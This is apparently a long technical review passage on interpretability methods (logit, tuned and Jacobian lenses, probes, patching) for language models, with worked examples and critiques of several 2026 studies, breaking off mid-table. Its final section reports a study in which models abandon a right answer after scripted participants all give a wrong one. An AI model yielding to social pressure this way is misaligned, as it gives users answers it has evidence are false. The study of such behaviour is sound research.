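The factorisation applies to a lens curve in a model of any size, because the lens normalises the state at every layer. In the 32-layer record discussed earlier, the logit difference is flat through layer 24 and rises at layer 25. If the difference was already positive, a write that cancels an invisible part of the state and halves the state's length would double the difference without adding any information about either answer. If the difference was zero, rescaling alone could not have produced the rise, except through the bias.

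The three-term identity for comparing checkpoints does not make this separation, because its state term Δh·w contains changes in both content and scale.

### A collapse that scale does not explain

A sudden loss of confidence can be mistaken for a problem of scale. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, studied models that pass the state through the same stack of layers several times. The released Ouro models normalise the state after every pass. Viakhirev and colleagues removed this step from all passes except the last, which leaves the readout unchanged. Earlier accounts predicted that the state would then grow without limit and make the model fail.

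Without the normalisation, Ouro-2.6B failed at evaluating Boolean circuits, a task with two possible answers and a chance level of 0.5. After four passes, the number used in training, its accuracy was 0.642 and its output entropy 0.95 bits with the normalisation, compared with zero and 12.11 bits without it. But the length of the state never exceeded 2.021 times its value after one pass.

The entropy alone would not rule out an effect of scale. If one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a logit of 12 and all the others have 0, halving the logits lowers that token's probability from about 0.76 to below 0.01. The accuracy of zero is better evidence against such an effect, because accuracy here depends only on the top token. A model that always gave one of the two permitted answers would score 0.5, so the top token must have been something else, and a change of scale cannot reorder the tokens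 in this way without a large bias.

A linear probe on the last state of the modified model reached 0.556, compared with 0.519 for a probe with shuffled labels and 0.674 for a probe on the released model. So the answer was largely gone from the modified model's last state, at least in a form that a linear probe can use. Viakhirev and colleagues call this a collapse of the readout, but strictly speaking, both models applied the same readout to different states.

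They repeated the experiment on their own small models, where they could retrain selected parts. Retraining only the final normalisation and the unembedding recovered about a third of the accuracy lost on the circuit task, and longer training barely helped. Retraining the last layer of the stack as well recovered all of it. Other small models, which never had the normalisation between passes, behaved in the opposite way to Ouro. Their states grew 4.84-fold over the passes, and their accuracy barely fell.

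### What to record and recompute

A final-position record can include σ for every layer at which it stores a lens reading. This adds one number per layer, and without it the content and scale factors cannot be separated afterwards from the logits alone. The frozen-scale test also needs the states themselves, or at least the last one from each run. If h' is the changed state, μ' its mean and σ the standard deviation from the original run, then

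frozen-scale logits = W_U · (γ ⊙ (h' − μ') / σ + β)

The table applies this to the earlier example, again without a bias. The last row shows a write that changes the state's direction but not its length.

| Change to the state | Length | Actual logits | Frozen-scale logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Invisible write | 20 | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Whole state doubled | 20 | (4, 2, 0) | (8, 4, 0) |
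| Visible write in favour of the second token | 10 | (2, 4, 0) | (2, 4, 0) |

The length is the same in the second and third rows, so recording length alone is not enough. The frozen-scale logits can also mislead readers who don't compare them with the actual logits. In the third row, they suggest a large increase in confidence, although the output has not changed.

Comparing token ranks as well as probabilities prevents most of the remaining confusion. The KL divergence between the first two rows is about 0.12 nats, so a study that reports only this number would find an effect, even though all three tokens keep their order. The logit difference between the top two tokens also falls from 2 to 1 without any new evidence for the second token. In the last row, the order does change, and freezing the scale makes no difference.

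The test covers only the final division by σ. Every attention and MLP block also normalises its own input, so an invisible write in an early layer can change what many later blocks compute. Measuring this effect requires rerunning those blocks.

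## When the lens lags behind the state

Recording σ removes one ambiguity from a lens curve, but the lens can still miss an answer that lies along a direction the readout does not use. If layer 20 writes the answer along such a direction, the curve stays flat until a later layer moves the answer into a direction the readout uses.

Suppose a state has two coordinates and, leaving out normalisation, the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit equals the first. After layer 20, the state is (0, 1) when the answer will be "Paris" and (0, −1) when it will be "Rome", so the lens gives a difference of 0 in both cases. The remaining layers add twice the second coordinate to the first, which gives final states of (2, 1) and (−2, −1) and logit differences of 2 and −2. On the lens curve, the whole preference appears after layer 20. But swapping the two states at layer 20 would swap the answers, so the state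 at that layer already determined the answer.

In this example, the later layers multiply the state by a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Anyone who knows that matrix can apply it to the state at layer 20 and get the right answer. In a real network, the later layers are nonlinear and attention brings in information from other positions, so no single matrix reproduces them exactly. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens approximate them in different ways.

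### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, train a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer and apply them before the readout:

tuned lens_ℓ = W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The procedure for one layer is as follows:

1. Freeze the model and start with A_ℓ as the identity matrix and b_ℓ as zero, which gives the logit lens.
2. Run the model on ordinary text and compare the lens's distribution at each position with the model's final distribution.
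3. Adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the KL divergence between the two, over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

The vector b_ℓ represents the average of what later layers add to the residual stream, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those the readout uses.

This correction matters much more for some models than for GPT-2. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, for both the logit lens and the model's final output. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half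 of the layers. In models like these, a late rise in the logit lens curve is weak evidence of late computation.

The weakness of the tuned lens is that its training rewards any cue that helps predict the output. Suppose attention copies the answer to the final position at layer 25, and the state at layer 20 contains only a cue to whether the text is about France or Italy. If that cue matches the final answer in 90% of the training texts, the best possible tuned lens gives "Paris" a probability of 90% at layer 20 whenever the text is about France. The answer has not arrived yet, and changing the cue might not affect what attention copies later.

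Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a question whose answer, "red", the model reaches by first identifying Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" as the top word from 38% of the network's depth onward, with "Mars" appearing only at lower ranks. The logit lens gave uninterpretable fragments below 58% of the depth, then "Mars" and later "red". In the first third of the network, A_ℓ was close to the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt.

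A trained map also depends on the text used to train it. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, fitted maps of this kind at layer 12 of a 24-layer Qwen model and counted how often the map's top token was among the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the full model's probability. A map fitted on prose succeeded for 66% of tokens in prose but only 17% in Python code. A map fitted on prose, code and a third kind of text succeeded for 64% in prose and 61% in code. A flat tuned-lens curve on an unusual kind of prompt may therefore come from a gap in the lens's training text.

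Good agreement on average can hide failures on the tokens that matter most. Kaplan also let three models output such a mid-layer prediction whenever its probability exceeded a threshold. When run in full, each model answered 60 arithmetic questions correctly. With early predictions, they answered between 10 and 28 correctly in the configuration with the best token-level agreement. Part of this drop may come from accumulated errors, since each output token becomes part of the next input. But most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict, so a map can match nearly all of them without producing the result of the calculation.

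### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find words that a state disposes the model to produce, now or later in the text. It uses a derivative in place of a trained fit:

1. For a state at layer ℓ and position t, compute how a small change in each coordinate would change each coordinate of the final state, at position t and at every later position. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
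2. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer.
3. Apply J_ℓ to the state and then the model's own readout.

J-lens_ℓ = W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity, the J-lens is the logit lens. In the two-coordinate example, J_ℓ is the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). In the example with the attention copy, the derivative with respect to the France cue is zero, because changing the cue does not change what attention brings in. The cue therefore does not affect the J-lens readout, although it makes the tuned lens readout misleading.

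The average includes later positions, so a word that ranks high at the final position may not be a candidate for the next token. Including later positions matters a good deal for the lens's performance. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out that versions restricted to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens in the paper's tests.

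Nanda also explains why a derivative should work better than a fit. A tiny change to a state doesn't alter what the later nonlinear steps do, so in his view the derivative shows what the state contains without further processing by the model. This is somewhat too strong, because the derivative on a single prompt can include later processing. Let f be 1 for France and −1 for Italy, let q be 1 if the prompt asks for a capital and 0 otherwise, and suppose that later layers add 2·f·q to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". The derivative with respect to f is 2q, so on a prompt that asks for a capital it is 2, which includes the later lookup in full. Averaging over prompts suppresses the lookup. If 5% of the prompts ask for a capital, the average derivative is only 0.1. Gurnee and colleagues call the averaging the key step. A lookup that the model performs in most contexts would therefore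 remain in the average, and the J-lens could then show the result of a computation that the model has not yet done.

The J-lens has no term corresponding to b_ℓ. A first-order approximation of the final state would start from some baseline and add J_ℓ times the deviation from it, but the J-lens leaves out the baseline. It therefore indicates which words a state promotes but may predict the actual output poorly. It also covers only single-token words.

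Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars", that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them, including the multi-step questions. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. An intervention on the multi-step questions gave better evidence than the readings alone. Removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

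The J-lens readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words, or whether the average Jacobian fails to capture it. The J-lens therefore confines the problem of unreadable layers to earlier layers but does not solve it.

### Two directions for the same word

Each lens gives every word a direction in the state. The logit lens uses the word's unembedding row at every layer, while the J-lens multiplies that row by the transpose of J_ℓ. Zahedi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two directions for 203 words in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

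| Layer | Share of depth | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 59% | 0.31 |
| 27 | 79% | 0.51 |
| 33 | 97% | 0.79 |

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cosine averaged over the whole vocabulary had already reached about 0.7 at 58% of the depth. The two figures cover different sets of words, but they suggest that the logit lens becomes a fair approximation at quite different depths in different models. Still, the practical difference in Gemma was modest, because when an answer was visible at all, the J-lens showed it only a layer or two before the logit lens.

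Zahedi and colleagues also tested each lens's direction for a new answer by adding it to the state at the last token. The added vector was as long as the state itself. With the logit lens direction, the new answer became the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. The J-lens direction achieved this only from layers 22 to 30. So a word written in the readout's coordinates can pass through most of the network and become the prediction. A flat logit lens curve in Gemma means the model has not yet written its answer in those coordinates, even though they are available.

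The result was the opposite when the experimenters changed what the model reasons from. In prompts that ask for a country's capital, they swapped one country for another at the country's token. At layer 20, swapping along the J-lens direction made the model give the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for the logit lens direction. The J-lens captures something that the later layers use and that the logit lens mostly does not capture.

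On prompts about antonyms and translations, however, the exchange succeeded for at most 7% of pairs with either direction. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word succeeded for 80% and 88%, so the state did contain the information. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked such words only about 200th at their own tokens, whereas it ranked countries first or second from layer 1 onwards. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging causes this, because J_ℓ preserves what a word does consistently across contexts. Unlike a name, "flat", which has 24 senses in the WordNet dictionary, does not behave consistently until the context has selected one.

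### The dispute over the J-lens

Independent experimenters fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 Small and found that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers they tested. Their main measure was the rank that each lens gave to the model's own top prediction on 60 prompts. The J-lens's median rank was in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer. On GPT-2 Medium, the J-lens did better at 1 of 23 layers, by a single rank.

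Their implementation looks sound. With J_ℓ set to the identity, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives agreed with numerical estimates. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of the original 30 changed little, and Gurnee and colleagues had found that 10 were enough to beat the other lenses on their tests, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the J-lens's poor results. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still lost at every layer.

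The experimenters present this as a test of the claim that the J-lens corrects for coordinates that change between layers. But in the original paper, Gurnee and colleagues report a similar ordering for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network. They regard this as "a feature rather than a defect", since they did not design the lens to anticipate the output. That explains the result on the main measure fairly well. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there is less for a correction to improve.

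The experimenters' other measure is harder to dismiss because it scored the words one to five positions further on, where the J-lens ought to have an advantage. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens did worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. On GPT-2 Medium, it did worse by 5.0 nats at the shortest distance and 7.3 at the longest. But this measure scores the prediction of an exact word at an exact position, while the J-lens averages over all later positions. Neither measure tests whether the lens recovers an intermediate concept, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open how much of the structure they describe exists in small models. The results are a good reason not to use the J-lens to follow next-token predictions in GPT-2, but they do not settle whether it can find intermediate steps in larger models.

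Comparing lenses by rank can mislead, because a lens can score well by favouring common tokens whatever the state contains. In one check, the experimenters kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, and the J-lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens came top across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

Nanda's review is much more favourable and includes a replication. Anthropic invited it and published it together with Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda and two co-workers fitted the J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts and reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors. They could not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks this could be because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a less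 capable model.

On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the final answer always had a larger one. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related. Swapping "France" could then work partly because it also changes "Paris". He is persuaded that the J-lens improves on the logit lens, but expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He would use it mainly to generate hypotheses to test with other methods.

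### Multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B

The logit lens, a probe and patching have been compared on multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B, a 28-layer model. The model outputs each digit of a product as a separate token. For 7 × 24 = 168, the state at "=" predicts "1", the state at "1" predicts "6", and the state at "6" predicts "8".

An independent experimenter used a natural-language autoencoder, a pair of models that Anthropic trained to translate Qwen's layer-20 states into text and back. The text usually described a different multiplication problem from the one Qwen was solving. In 90.5% of cases, the relevant digit of the answer stated in the text matched the digit that Qwen then output, compared with 15% for shuffled pairs. Yet the logit lens gave that digit a very low probability at layer 20.

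The digit in the autoencoder's text may be one that Qwen had already computed in a form the logit lens misses, or one that the translating model computed itself, since it started as a copy of Qwen and can do arithmetic. In 88 of 137 cases where Qwen output a wrong digit, the text pointed to the same wrong digit. The translating model is therefore unlikely to have simply solved the problem correctly, but it could have continued from the same partial results and made the same mistake. When the experimenter changed the digit in the text and translated the edited text back into a state, Qwen output the new digit only about 5% of the time.

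A researcher from Anthropic's interpretability team then tried patching. They ran Qwen on many prompts of the form "For example, 7x24=168" and saved its states at every layer, at "=" and at the digits of the answer. They then patched averages of these states into the model, using three schemes. One scheme inserted the average state for a given answer, with a separate vector at "=" and at each of the first two digits. Patching at layer 20 gave the inserted answer a very low probability. This probability rose over layers 22 to 24, with some variation between operands, digits and schemes. By layer 24 the effect was complete in every case, while the logit lens readout had barely started to change.

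Averaging the states from problems with the same answer, such as 7 × 24 and 12 × 14, mostly keeps what those problems have in common. The success of the averaged patch at layer 24 is strong evidence that the states contained the answer in a form the remaining layers could use. Its failure at layer 20 is harder to interpret, because Qwen may not have computed the answer yet, or later attention may have used information about the original operands from earlier positions and overridden the patch.

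The experimenter then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the output digit. At layer 20, the probe was right 50.8% of the time, and the digit was among its top three predictions 90% of the time. But the probe was about as confident at layer 5, where the experimenter doubts that Qwen had begun to multiply. Their explanation is that attention had already brought information about the operands to that position before the MLPs processed it.

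A probe can turn such ingredients into a good guess. The first digit of a three-digit product depends on the sum of the operands' logarithms. For 7 and 24, the sum in base 10 is about 0.85 + 1.38 = 2.23, and any sum from 2 to about 2.30 means the first digit is 1. If the state contained the logarithm of each operand, a linear probe could add them and predict the digit from the sum, even if no layer of the model had done so. Nobody has shown that this probe worked this way, but its accuracy measures what a trained classifier can calculate from the state, which may be more than the model has calculated. The Anthropic researcher therefore prefers patching, where information in the state has an effect only if the model's own later layers can use it.

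### When lens, probe and patch disagree

The table lists what each main combination of results implies for one layer and position, when the patched-in state comes from a run with a different answer.

| Logit lens | Probe | Patch | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Succeeds | Changes the answer | The state holds the answer, or what later layers need to produce it, in coordinates that the readout does not use |
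| No answer | Succeeds | Little effect | The state holds ingredients or correlates of the answer, or later attention overrides the patch |
| No answer | Fails | Changes the answer | Later layers use information that a linear probe cannot decode |
| Shows the answer | Succeeds | Little effect | The answer is readable, but the model does not depend on it at this position |
| Shows the answer | Succeeds | Changes the answer | The state is sufficient, and exchanging only the word's direction can test whether that direction carries the effect |

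Zahedi and colleagues found that, in two-step questions, the intermediate entity was readable at the answer position but the model did not use it there, as in the fourth row. For Qwen, layer 20 fits the second row, and layer 24 fits the first if the probe still succeeds there. A lens and a probe can both pick up the same information that the model does not use, so their agreement adds less than it may seem to.

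In the 32-layer record, the logit difference rises at layer 25. If a patch at layer 22 produced the other run's answer, that would rule out the claim that the two runs first diverged after layer 24. But the state at layer 22 could contain either a finished answer or only the material from which later layers compute one. Repeating the patch with an average over many prompts that share the answer but differ in everything else, as in the Qwen experiment, helps distinguish these possibilities.

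## When the state holds an answer the model does not give

A lens and a probe can disagree even when a model answers correctly. When it answers wrongly, the disagreement can look like proof of a readout failure, because the probe finds the right answer and the model outputs another. But this can happen in at least three ways:

- The right answer is unused. A probe can decode it, but no later component acts on it.
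- The right answer is outweighed. Later components use it and raise its logit, but something else raises the logit of a wrong answer further.
- The right answer is suppressed. A late component writes against it, so its logit falls.

### Unused, outweighed or suppressed

A probe's accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, because a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a probe may instead pick up something correlated with its label, such as word frequency when the label is part of speech.

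*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) directly tests whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes from its states. The study breaks the states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each state as a sum of a few learned directions. It ranks the features by how closely they align with a probe, and separately by how strongly the model's output responds to them. Ablating features that ranked high in both rankings flipped the output much more often than ablating the same number that ranked high only in the probe ranking. A probe can therefore rely on many features that are irrelevant to the model's answer.

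Separating an outweighed answer from a suppressed one requires a third token for comparison. Suppose a model must count a letter that occurs twice in a word, and that a late block either raises the logit of "1" by 2 or lowers the logit of "2" by 2. Counting only these three tokens, the results are:

| | Logits of "1", "2", "3" | Probability of "2" | P("1") − P("2") | Logit of "2" minus logit of "3" |
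|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | (1, 2, 0) | 0.67 | −0.42 | 2 |
| Block promotes "1" | (3, 2, 0) | 0.26 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Block suppresses "2" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0 |

In both cases the model switches to "1", the probability of "2" falls by more than half, and the logit difference between the two tokens changes by the same amount. Only the last column distinguishes the cases. The reference token is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so lowering the logit of "2" by 2 gives the same probabilities as raising every other logit by 2.

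### What the probes found in character counting

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that language models suppress right answers of this kind. They gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families.

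On 10,000 prompts whose right answers were split equally among "1", "2" and "3", the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost regardless of the word, and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2" and reached about 40%.

The probes did much better. Datta and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer, with up to 1,000 words per count, and tested it on words it had not seen. The results for Qwen2.5-3B depended on the position:

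| Position of the state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the word | Count within that token | Above 90% in the first layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% at every layer |

At the last token of the word, probes on the other models also exceeded 80% at most layers. They worked whether or not the model answered correctly.

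These accuracies show that the states contain a good deal of information about spelling, but not that the model had counted the letter in the question. Each probe handled only one letter, so the choice of letter could come from the probe's weights rather than from the model. If the state contained the spelling of "distribution", the probe for "i" could output three and the probe for "t" two, even if the model had never connected the word with the question. The subtitle of *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction between a "prompt-independent word store" and a "late, question-driven signal".

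A probe may also use properties of the word that correlate with the count. Datta and colleagues kept the training and test words separate, which prevents a probe from memorising words. But a word with three e's tends to be longer than a word with one, and a probe can learn this pattern from the training words and apply it to the test words. *Character Information in Language Models* shows how strong such cues can be. When the test words were matched only for length, a predictor given just the number of letters that were repeats got the count right 59% of the time. When the number of repeats was also fixed, that predictor did no better than always giving the most common answer. But a predictor given only the set of letters in the word still scored 40%, against 27% for the most common answer.

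### Did late layers suppress the count?

To find where the right count loses, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before each attention block, before each MLP and after the last layer. They used about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly, and tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the right count. This gap widened in the last layers, and they attributed each increase to the block between two readings:

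| Block | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | About 4% of probability mass | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | About 9% | About 0.2% |
| MLP in the last layer | About 8% | About 7.5% |

Datta and colleagues call these blocks negative components and conclude that the blocks suppress the right count. The gap can't establish this. In the worked example, promoting "1" widens the gap more than suppressing "2" does. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures both a rise in the wrong answer and a fall in the right one. They also report that Qwen's final layer raises the probability of its habitual answer by about 30%, which is promotion.

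Some widening also follows from using prompts the model gets wrong. On these prompts, the model's answer is by definition more probable than the right count after the last layer. In early layers, the lens gives digits little probability, so the gap starts close to zero and has to widen somewhere. A model that guessed at random would produce the same pattern, and Llama-3.2-3B nearly does guess at random. The finding is therefore only that the gap widens late. Curves for prompts whose right answer is "1" would be informative, because a block that promotes "1" regardless of the word should help Qwen on those prompts.

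Datta and colleagues also ran activation patching. They paired a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" with one that changed the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. No attention head stood out as carrying letter information to the final position. Restoration was below 5% and scattered over many layers. As support for suppression, they cite one head in Qwen2.5-3B whose clean output moved the model away from the right count, with a score of about −0.10 to −0.15. They say this head is in the final layer but label it L32, although the model has 36 layers.

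This score is weak evidence about the failures. For the patching pairs, Datta and colleagues required the right count's logit to exceed the average of its two main competitors in the clean run. They did not require this for the wrong answers in the lens analysis, so the two analyses cover different sets of prompts. They also weighted each score by its own size when averaging, so a head that scores −0.15 in one case out of ten and 0 in the rest gets an average of −0.15 instead of −0.015.

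The experiments show competition, in which the last layers move the prediction towards a habitual answer. They did not include ablating the late MLPs, so it is unknown whether the right count would win without them. Comparing the right count's logit with that of a neutral token before and after each block would show whether the right count's logit also falls.

### How similar conjectures fared

Researchers have used interventions to test for late suppression in other tasks, with mixed results. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), patching the whole residual state had suggested that late layers suppress the right answer, and the researchers suspected that the MLPs were responsible. They then patched the output of each MLP on 160 pairs of prompts. No single MLP in layers 28 to 35 had an effect comparable in size to that of the whole-state patches,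 so they dropped the conjecture.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) supports a role for late MLPs, mainly as a group. It studies math problems on which models write a plus sign instead of a minus sign, or the reverse. In three of five models, removing a selected set of late MLPs reduced the wrong sign's lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits, more than removing random sets of layers did. Except in the Llama model, removing a single MLP never reduced the lead by more than 0.63 logits. In Phi, another of the five models, no removal had much effect. Testing one MLP at a time can therefore miss a real contribution.

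Late layers can also move a model towards the right answer. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) examines items on which a model leans towards the wrong answer in its middle layers but then gives the right one. In one version of the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, weakening the late layers' contribution changed the answer on 48% of the items with the strongest wrong lean and on none of those with the weakest. In another version, the difference was much smaller (50% against 36%) and not statistically significant.

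*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives a better demonstration of suppression, in which the suppressed answer is wrong. The model must choose between a correct name and a competitor that the prompt repeats. Transplanting one attention head from the finished model into an earlier checkpoint closed 68% of the gap between the two, because that head removes support from the competitor. Also transplanting the eight heads that write most strongly in favour of the correct name raised this to 88%. In a smaller model, multiplying the immature head's output by up to 16 barely helped. Training therefore changed what the head computes, not just the size of its output.

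### Zeroing the MLP behind a wrong digit

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Sohan Venkatesh ablated the suspected MLPs in a counting task. He asked five instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

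The result that a probe recovered the right count at every layer comes from 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 copies. Each copy is one token, and the prompts differ only in the list, so the position of the last token equals the count plus a constant. A probe that detected only the length of the prompt would therefore score perfectly. Adding instructions of varying length would separate the count from the prompt length.

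Venkatesh labelled the source of a wrong number by applying the logit lens at three points in a layer and noting which number ranked highest at each. If the top-ranked number changed between the last two points, he labelled the MLP as the source.

| Model and layer | Entering the layer | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

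He concludes that these MLPs overwrite a correctly encoded count. In the 1B model, however, the MLP replaced 12, which is also wrong. In the 3B model it replaced 10, which is right for ten apples, but the lens also showed 10 at that point for lists of 11 and 12, so it is hard to regard the 10 as the model's count.

Venkatesh then tested the labels with ablations. For the 1B model, he replaced the MLP's output with zeros. For the 3B model, he also tried replacing it with its average on lists of distinct words. The table gives the models' answers. A label is useful to the extent that ablating its MLP brings the answer closer to the list length.

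| Apples in the list | 1B, intact | 1B, layer 14 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

The 1B result does not confirm the label. With ten apples, the case that produced the label, the model still answered 8 after the MLP was ablated. At lengths 12 and 15, the answer changed from one wrong number to another, and at length 8 the ablation made a correct answer wrong. Other layers may also write 8, or may compensate when the MLP's write is removed.

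For the 3B model, the label is partly right. Zeroing the MLP moved the logit difference towards the right number at every length, by 1.5 to 5.0. With ten apples, the difference moved by 2.25, but the model still answered 14. Replacing the MLP's output with an average moved it by 3.75, and the model answered 11. But the intact model also answers 11 when it counts ten distinct words, so the inserted average may itself favour 11.

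So the MLP in layer 26 pushes the 3B model towards the wrong number. We can't tell whether it raises 14 or lowers 10, because Venkatesh reports only the difference between their logits. The push also depends on the layer's input. Measured directly, the MLP favoured the wrong number by 1.75 logits when spaces separated the apples, but the right one by 4.13 when commas did. When the question began with "how many", the MLP still favoured the wrong number by 1.06, yet the model answered correctly.

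### A late write changes the state

Suppose an ablation showed that the last MLP suppresses the right count. The MLP's write is part of the last residual state. If "2" leads "1" by 1 logit before that write, and the write changes the lead by −2, then "1" already leads by 1 in the state that the readout receives. Suppression by the MLP would therefore be a late-layer explanation, not a strict readout explanation.

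Evidence for a strict readout explanation has to come from the last state, as it did with the final-layer probe in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Datta and colleagues obtained their best accuracies at the tokens of the word itself, but the readout does not use those positions when the model predicts the count.

The two explanations also suggest different repairs. If a late MLP suppresses the answer, the obvious target is that MLP or whatever triggers it, since changing the unembedding matrix would at best work around the problem.

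### Yes/no questions about causes

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang asked models about short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such prompts, a linear probe trained only on commonsense stories recovered the answer each story supports at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own yes/no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

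Despite these numbers, it is not fully clear what the probe decoded. Half of the prompts are about whether A causes B and half are about whether B causes A, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the question's format. They also built stricter sets of questions for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they left two of these sets out of the probe's training, the probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 0.083, while the model answered every question in that set correctly. On those questions, the model cannot have relied on the direction the probe had learned.

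They tested the use of the decoded information with three interventions after the last block of Qwen2.5-7B, at the final position:

1. They removed a direction associated with the answer. The KL divergence between the model's outputs on a question and on its reversed version fell by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.
2. They changed how far the state extends along that direction. Yes/no accuracy moved by at most 0.025.
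3. They took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole state with one from a commonsense question that it had answered correctly. The model then got 24 of the 42 right, compared with 13 when the state came from a random question.

Only the readout comes after the last block, so the first result shows that the readout responds to this direction. The information therefore affects the output probabilities, although it does not determine the answer. The third result provides little evidence about unexpressed knowledge, because replacing everything the readout receives makes the model repeat its output for the donor question. The figure of 24 is just the number of times the donor's "yes" or "no" happened to be the required answer.

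The same model did far better, with an accuracy of 0.988, when it chose between two written-out causal directions labelled A and B. The correct direction seems to have always been option A, so this figure is hard to interpret. Changing the question also changes the model's states, so even a real improvement would not show that the original failure was in the readout.

### Agents that yield to a majority

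In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) decoded the "bridge", an intermediate step towards the right answer, rather than the answer itself. They had a language model complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model completed the statement again. The bridge in this example is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions.

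They checked whether the bridge was among the top 100 tokens of a lens reading at the position where the model's second answer begins, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated bridge. For cases in which the model gave in, the results, averaged over layers chosen in advance, were:

| Model | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
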